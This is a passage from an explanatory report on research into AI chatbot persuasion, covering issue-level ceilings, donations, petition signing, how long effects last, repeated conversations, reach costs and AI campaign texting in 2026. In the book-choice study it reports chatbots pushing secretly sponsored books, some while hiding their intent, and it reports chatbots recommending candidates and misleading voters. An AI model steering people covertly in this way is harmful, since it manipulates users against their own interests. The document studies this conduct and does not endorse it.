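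Both experiments allow a rough test of whether people move by the same fraction of the distance available to them. Someone with a belief of 90 can fall further than someone at 50. In the Kirk experiment, belief fell about 1.6 points more for each extra 10 points of initial belief (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.0). The chatbot reduced an average belief of roughly 63 by 7.5 points, or about 12%. If it had reduced everyone's belief by that same fraction, the extra fall would have been about 1.2 points. In the Trump experiment, initial belief made no significant difference, but the margin of error was wide enough to include the same pattern.

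### Whether topics cap the effect or multiply it

A topic could hold persuasion down in several ways, with different consequences for larger models. It might change the effect by a fixed amount, whoever is arguing. It might multiply the persuader's ability, so that a resistant topic halves the effect of a weak model and a strong one alike. Or it might set a ceiling that only strong persuaders reach. In this invented example, each cell gives the effect of a weak persuader, then that of a strong one:

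| Influence of the topic | Resistant topic (points) | Receptive topic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 2 → 4 | 6 → 8 |
| Multiplier | 2 → 4 | 4 → 8 |
| Ceiling of 4 on the resistant topic | 4 → 4 | 4 → 8 |

The single-message experiment has the best data on differences between issues because it tested 24 models on all ten issues. The average effect was 5.77 points, with a standard deviation of 2.32 points between issues. The gain from model size also varied by issue. A tenfold increase in size corresponds to an average gain of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between issues (1.26 and 0.87 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size).

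Messages about affirmative action had a small effect, and larger models gained little. Messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, and the gains from model size were also much larger. In their 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues read this pattern in both absolute and proportional terms. If doubling a model's size adds 1 point where messages shift opinion by 8 points on average, and half a point where they shift it by 4, the first gain is twice as large in absolute terms. In proportional terms, both effects grow by one eighth, as a multiplier would produce.

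The estimates count against a fixed amount, which would give every issue the same slope. They do not fit a pure multiplier neatly either. Average effects varied between issues by 40% of their mean ($2.32/5.77$), so a multiplier would make the slopes vary by 40% as well, for a standard deviation of

$$0.40 \times 1.26 \approx 0.5.$$

The estimate of 0.87 is higher, although its interval runs from 0.52 to 1.56. A pure multiplier would also produce a correlation near 1 between slopes and average effects. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86. Larger models probably gain more on receptive issues, but with ten issues even that is uncertain.

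The four negatively worded positions may have obscured the relationship. If small models often argued for the wrong side, the slope would be steeper on those issues for reasons unrelated to how persuadable people were. This can't fully explain the differences in slope, because affirmative action was one of the four and had a shallow slope.

Even a positive correlation would not rule out ceilings, because an issue with a low ceiling would also have a small average effect and a shallow slope. To tell a ceiling from a multiplier, researchers would need to check whether the curve for each issue flattens at its own height. The experiment had only about 35 readers per issue for each small model, far too few to trace ten separate curves.

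Comparing strong and weaker persuaders is a better way to test for a ceiling. In the 2026 experiments, AI outperformed the human persuaders by at least 3.0 points on every issue. If opinions on any of those issues could not shift further than the humans had shifted them, AI's lead there should have been close to zero. However, the debaters had chosen the ten issues, which may not have included the most resistant topics.

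The results for opponents also suggest a multiplier, because better methods raised the effect by about 70% both among opponents and overall. Together with the leads on individual issues, these results make a multiplier the better description of the effects measured so far, although the issue-level slopes alone support it only weakly. The multiplier cannot hold indefinitely, because people's answers eventually reach the end of the measuring scale.

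If a better model also multiplies the effect in elections, one that is 50% more persuasive would raise a 2-point effect on an American presidential race to 3 points, and a 10-point effect in Canada or Poland to 15. If voters in those countries already shift as much as they can, the better model would have no additional effect.

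## Actions, lasting change and attention outside the survey

Almost every effect so far comes from ratings that paid participants gave minutes after a conversation. Campaigns want people to vote, sign or donate, sometimes months later, and have to get their attention before persuading them. Action, lasting change and attention may each have a different limit from stated opinion, and a larger model might help with some of them but not others.

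### Donations and petitions

In the last of their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, each person talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a chatbot about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

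| Persuader | People | Extra donation per person (pence) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |

The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. So a limit on people's generosity can't explain why the canvassers raised so little.

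The size of the effect also depends on what the persuader asks for. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had earlier measured donations after conversations in which the model was used mainly to get people to sign a petition. Those conversations raised donations by only 4.9% of the bonus.

Signatures were the main outcome of that study, which covered 14,779 British adults in two experiments. Participants discussed a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or protecting trees, with one of several leading models, except for a control group that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards, participants could open a separate page and sign with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only completed signatures. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September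 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The researchers also changed the prompts and some of the petitions between the two experiments, so the increase is not good evidence that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition, while opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support it. Supporters have little room to move on an opinion scale, but they can still be persuaded to sign. A limit on how far opinions shift therefore need not limit how many people a persuader can get to act.

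### Whether effects on opinion predict effects on action

The earlier findings on scale would probably carry over to action if the models and prompts that were most persuasive in opinion surveys also got the most people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing effects on opinion and on action across experimental conditions. In the 2025 experiment, which combined five models with three types of prompt, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

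Neither figure differs significantly from zero, but with so few conditions, they leave a lot open. The standard approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ conditions is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which gives −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Chance variation in each condition's effects also pulls the correlation towards zero. There could be a moderate relationship that the experiments were too small to detect.

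Comparing the prompts gives clearer evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. In 2025, telling the model to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points respectively. In 2026, the information prompt was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. People who felt they had learned more changed their opinions more, but they were no more likely to sign.

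Supplying many facts is the most successful method in the opinion experiments. If it does little to get people to act, then the number of claims a model makes and a larger model's greater knowledge matter less for action than for opinion. Other skills might matter more. The most effective strategy in 2026 raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model choose among all the other strategies, which included asking people to plan when they would sign and getting them to make small commitments first.

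All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, a fairly narrow range, while their effects on support ran from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The effects on signing may be so similar because only a certain share of people will sign a petition for a stranger, however good the argument. Or most of the increase may come from discussing the petition and hearing a direct request, which even a mediocre persuader could manage. The experiments included only leading models and no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a weak persuader would get nearly as many signatures.

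### Choosing a book

In a test of commercial persuasion, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They then promoted these books in different ways:

| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
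| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, but hiding its intent | 40.7% |

Measured against the search engine, the persuasive chatbot won over half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else:

$$f = \frac{61.2 - 22.4}{100 - 22.4} = 50\%.$$

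This effect is much larger than most effects on political opinion, and it can't be explained by the sponsored books being better, because they were chosen at random. But the readers were choosing among free books and may have had no strong preference, which would make their choices easy to influence.

Salvi and colleagues also measured how much people valued the book they had chosen, by offering to swap it for $1. Across the five conditions, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers take this as evidence of real conviction, because people persuaded by the chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. The result is also consistent with the chatbot changing which book people took without making them want any book more. With about 400 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of five or six percentage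 points.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five more percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. People can evidently regret a choice once they learn how a seller influenced it, though most who had kept their book still wanted it.

The five models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the openly available Qwen3 235b, did not differ significantly from one another. This is weak evidence of a shared limit, because only about 80 people talked with each model in each condition. If 60% of them chose a sponsored book, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about ±15 points, so the experiment could have missed quite large differences.

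People had little at stake in these studies, only a signature, a free book or part of a £1 bonus. The results don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, or show how AI could affect the way people vote or use their savings.

### How much of the effect lasts

When researchers contact people again weeks or months later, most of the shift in opinion has usually gone. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) followed people for five weeks after they either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigrants' access to college or watched a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after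 the 2026 experiments with experts and got answers from 2,782.

| Persuader | Delay | Effect at once | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conversation | 1 month | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| GPT-4o, 200-word message | 1 month | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, conversation | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 | 57% |
| Teacher's video | 5 weeks | 0.35 on a five-point scale | 0.20 | 56% |
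| AI in the expert experiments | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Humans in the expert experiments | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

How much of the effect lasts depends partly on the measure. On one of the three questions behind the five-point index, Chen and colleagues found that conversations raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points immediately, and that 5 points of that gain remained later. That is 38% of the initial effect, compared with 57% on the full index.

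Opinions seem to return quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only

$$0.4^5 \approx 1\%$$

would remain after five months. AI's later effect of 1.9 points has an interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and even its lower end is 3% of the original effect. The comparison mixes different models and issues, but a small part of the change probably lasts much longer than the rest.

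Fading could limit lasting change in two ways. If opinions lose a fixed share of their initial shift, a more persuasive model still has a larger lasting effect. But friends, news and long-held values might instead pull opinions back to within a point or two of where they began, however far they had moved. A more persuasive model would then produce almost no additional lasting change.

The evidence on lasting change is mixed. Conversation with GPT-4o led the short message by 2.7 points at first but by only 0.2 a month later, as one would expect if lasting change had a low limit. But AI still led the human persuaders by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) after 5 to 10 months, down from 5.6. If the gap had shrunk at the same rate as AI's own effect, it would have been 0.8 points, which is within that interval. Stronger persuasion therefore produced at least some extra lasting change in the expert experiments.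 The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, though AI's lead remained after they weighted the results to account for people who did not return.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 to divide. They could not detect an effect of either the earlier AI conversation or the canvassers. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with an interval of −2.2 to 5.0. In the case of opinions, 14% of AI's effect lasted. If the same share of the original donation difference had lasted, it would have been about 2 pence, and the experiment cannot tell whether that much remained or none did.

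The fading of persuasive effects matters less for actions people take only once. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm is gone by the next morning, and a campaign needs its effect to last only until people vote. But in their field experiments, Kalla and Broockman found the smallest effects near election day, which suggests that last-minute persuasion is difficult.

### Repeated conversations

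A persuader could counter fading by coming back. Suppose that each conversation moves opinion by $E$ points and that a share $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect just after each one approaches

$$E + rE + r^2E + \dots = \frac{E}{1-r}.$$

For a 10-point effect and 40% survival from month to month, monthly conversations would give:

| Conversation | Effect just after (points) | Effect a month later (points) |
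|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| Third | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| After many | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The effect levels off because people forget as much between conversations as they gain from the next one. This is not a fixed limit on persuadability, because a more persuasive model would level off at a proportionally higher point. For example, a model with an immediate effect of 15 points would level off at 25 points just after a conversation and 10 points a month later.

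The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. A person may have heard the best arguments already, and one who keeps moving will eventually reach the end of the scale. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues review earlier experiments on partisan news. In one, a second exposure added less than the first, and others suggest that repetition may add nothing. The researchers' own experiments showed that the effect of a short article or video clip can last about a week. They concluded that testing whether such effects accumulate would take an unrealistic number of people.

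Repetition can also make people's views diverge. In an experiment by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand over time and became more likely to support action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the messages more tiring and became less likely to support action. The average across both groups could stay flat while many people's views kept changing.

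Similar research should be easier with chatbots than with news clips, because conversations have larger effects. Researchers could randomly assign people to have a conversation in the first month, the second month, both or neither. If the first conversation still contributes 4 points at the time of the second, people who had both should finish about 4 points beyond those who had only the second. If the second conversation alone takes people to their limit, the two groups should finish with the same average score. If answers vary as much as they did in the *Science* study, about 500 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of telling these outcomes apart. Researchers would also need to use models of different sizes to learn about scale.

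Akbulut and colleagues did not measure political opinions in their five-day experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work.

### Voice and video

All of the AI conversations described so far took place in text. A voice could convey warmth or confidence that text does not, and people can listen while doing something else, so speech might make conversations more persuasive and more people willing to have them. Speech would also remove AI's speed advantage over people who have to type.

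Research on political messages gives little reason to expect a large gain from video. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one large study that found only a small persuasive advantage for video over text, and another in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the teacher's video was about as persuasive as the text chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later. The two also differed in speaker, argument and whether participants could reply, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of video. None of these studies tested a model that speaks or appears on screen, or compared large and small models in these formats.

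Legal rules may limit the reach of spoken AI persuasion before it hits a limit on its effectiveness. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the calls prompted the Federal Communications Commission to make AI-generated voice calls illegal.

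### Who will talk to a chatbot

People in paid surveys have already agreed to take part. To find out how hard it is to interest others, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot about a political issue. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. When they offered $1 per conversation, they got 102 conversations for about $264. They compared these costs with those of paid participants on Prolific and unskippable YouTube advertisements.

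| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Conversation, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Conversation, paid $1, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Conversation through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

On these figures, a conversation costs less than an advertisement for each person persuaded, although it is about 50 to 70 times as expensive to arrange. But this ranking depends on assuming that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect in real life, while an advertisement keeps only 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked, and the median was 14%.

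At the experts' median, the YouTube advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about

$$\frac{\$0.05}{0.14 \times 0.05} \approx \$7$$

per vote, far less than any of the conversations. The researchers acknowledge that both assumptions may favour the chatbot, and they found that people recruited through Meta engaged with it less readily than those on Prolific. Their estimates show that attention is expensive but do not establish that AI persuades voters more cheaply.

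Hedrih (2026) suggests in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that people may also trust a chatbot more when they meet it in a scientific study. If so, its persuasive effect would shrink in a real campaign. In the experiment on immigration, though, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

A larger obstacle was that few people were willing to listen. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. The researchers estimate that the advertisement would win about 57,000 votes if it reached 130 million American adults with the same success. They consider this optimistic, since people respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to most others.

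Those conversations used models from late 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that seven newer models shifted opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. That increases the effect of each conversation but not the number of people who have one.

When listeners are scarce, the cost of reaching them can even give a campaign more reason to use the best model it can get. Each unpaid conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model accounted for about 5 cents. A model ten times as expensive to run would raise the total by 12%, to $4.13, so it would pay for itself if it were more than 12% more persuasive.

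AI also seems good at keeping a conversation going. Even when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed, its conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. The platform ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes, so some of the difference may come from debaters who took too long to reply.

### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns in the United States began using AI conversations on a large scale before researchers had tested them in the field. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of midterm candidates used language models to text voters, mainly to hear their concerns but sometimes to change their minds.

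The response rates resemble those of the Meta advertisement. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or around 1% (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). The company also said that 5% to 10% of people respond to texts at all.

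Taylor won easily, but there was no randomly chosen group of voters who received no messages, so the result does not show whether the assistant helped. A rough calculation suggests that its conversations mattered little. If they had the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, 10,000 of them would have won 500 votes. The invitations may have had a larger effect. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research in which ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. Among 1.1 million recipients, that would mean about 2,750 extra voters, though not all would have supported Taylor.

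A randomised experiment during Brazil's October 2026 elections could provide better evidence. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes the experiment, in which people who distrust electoral institutions have short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp. The experiment concerns trust in elections and belief in conspiracies rather than support for a candidate, but it takes place on an app that people already use.

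Many people also consult chatbots unprompted. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to AI for election information and that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates. Persuasion in these conversations would not have to overcome the low response rates of campaign texts. But campaigns do not control these chatbots' answers, so the power to influence these users lies mostly with the companies that run the chatbots.

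### From one conversation to total influence

A campaign's total influence is roughly the product of four quantities:

$$\text{votes gained} = \text{people contacted} \times \text{share who talk} \times \text{immediate effect} \times \text{share that lasts},$$

where the immediate effect is the share of people in conversation whose vote changes. A human-side limit on a single encounter would cap only the immediate effect. If a million people receive a message, 1% of them talk and a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign gains 500 votes. A model that is 15% more persuasive, about what the *Science* study's trend predicts from a tenfold increase in compute, raises this to 575. Doubling the share who talk raises it to 1,000.

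Reach also varies far more than persuasiveness does. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Ordinary content with a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than very persuasive content with a small one.

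Media and misinformation researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued that mass persuasion is hard whatever the tool, because attention is limited and every message competes with others and with what people already believe. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this and add that platforms may tighten identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for persuasive models to reach people. These are strong reasons to doubt that a better model would transform an election by itself, but they are little evidence of how far a conversation with it would change someone's views, since people might be highly persuadable and still be too busy to listen.

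Competition could also keep net influence low. If two equally persuasive models argue opposite sides to the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out, even if each would have moved opinion by 10 points alone. A campaign would then benefit only from the difference between its model and its opponent's. If tenfold more compute adds 1.6 points, as in the *Science* study's trend, having the larger model could still matter in a close race. That advantage would disappear once people had reached a true limit on persuadability. The experiments on donations, petitions and books tested only one side at a time, so they do not measure how much of an effect would remain after an equally skilled reply.

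None of these studies tested whether model size affects actions, lasting change or willingness to talk. The donation experiment used one model. The petition and book experiments used several but did not isolate the effect of size. In the *Science* study, the month-long follow-up covered only GPT-4o, and the comparison of sizes used opinions measured right after the conversation. The later follow-up combined the results of several models. It is therefore unknown whether the gains larger models show in changing immediate opinions extend to these other outcomes.

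Researchers could test this practically with petitions, by asking a small and a large model with the same post-training to collect signatures for the same causes. They would need about 1,600 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in signing rates. The total would be less than half the number of people who took part in either of the existing petition experiments.
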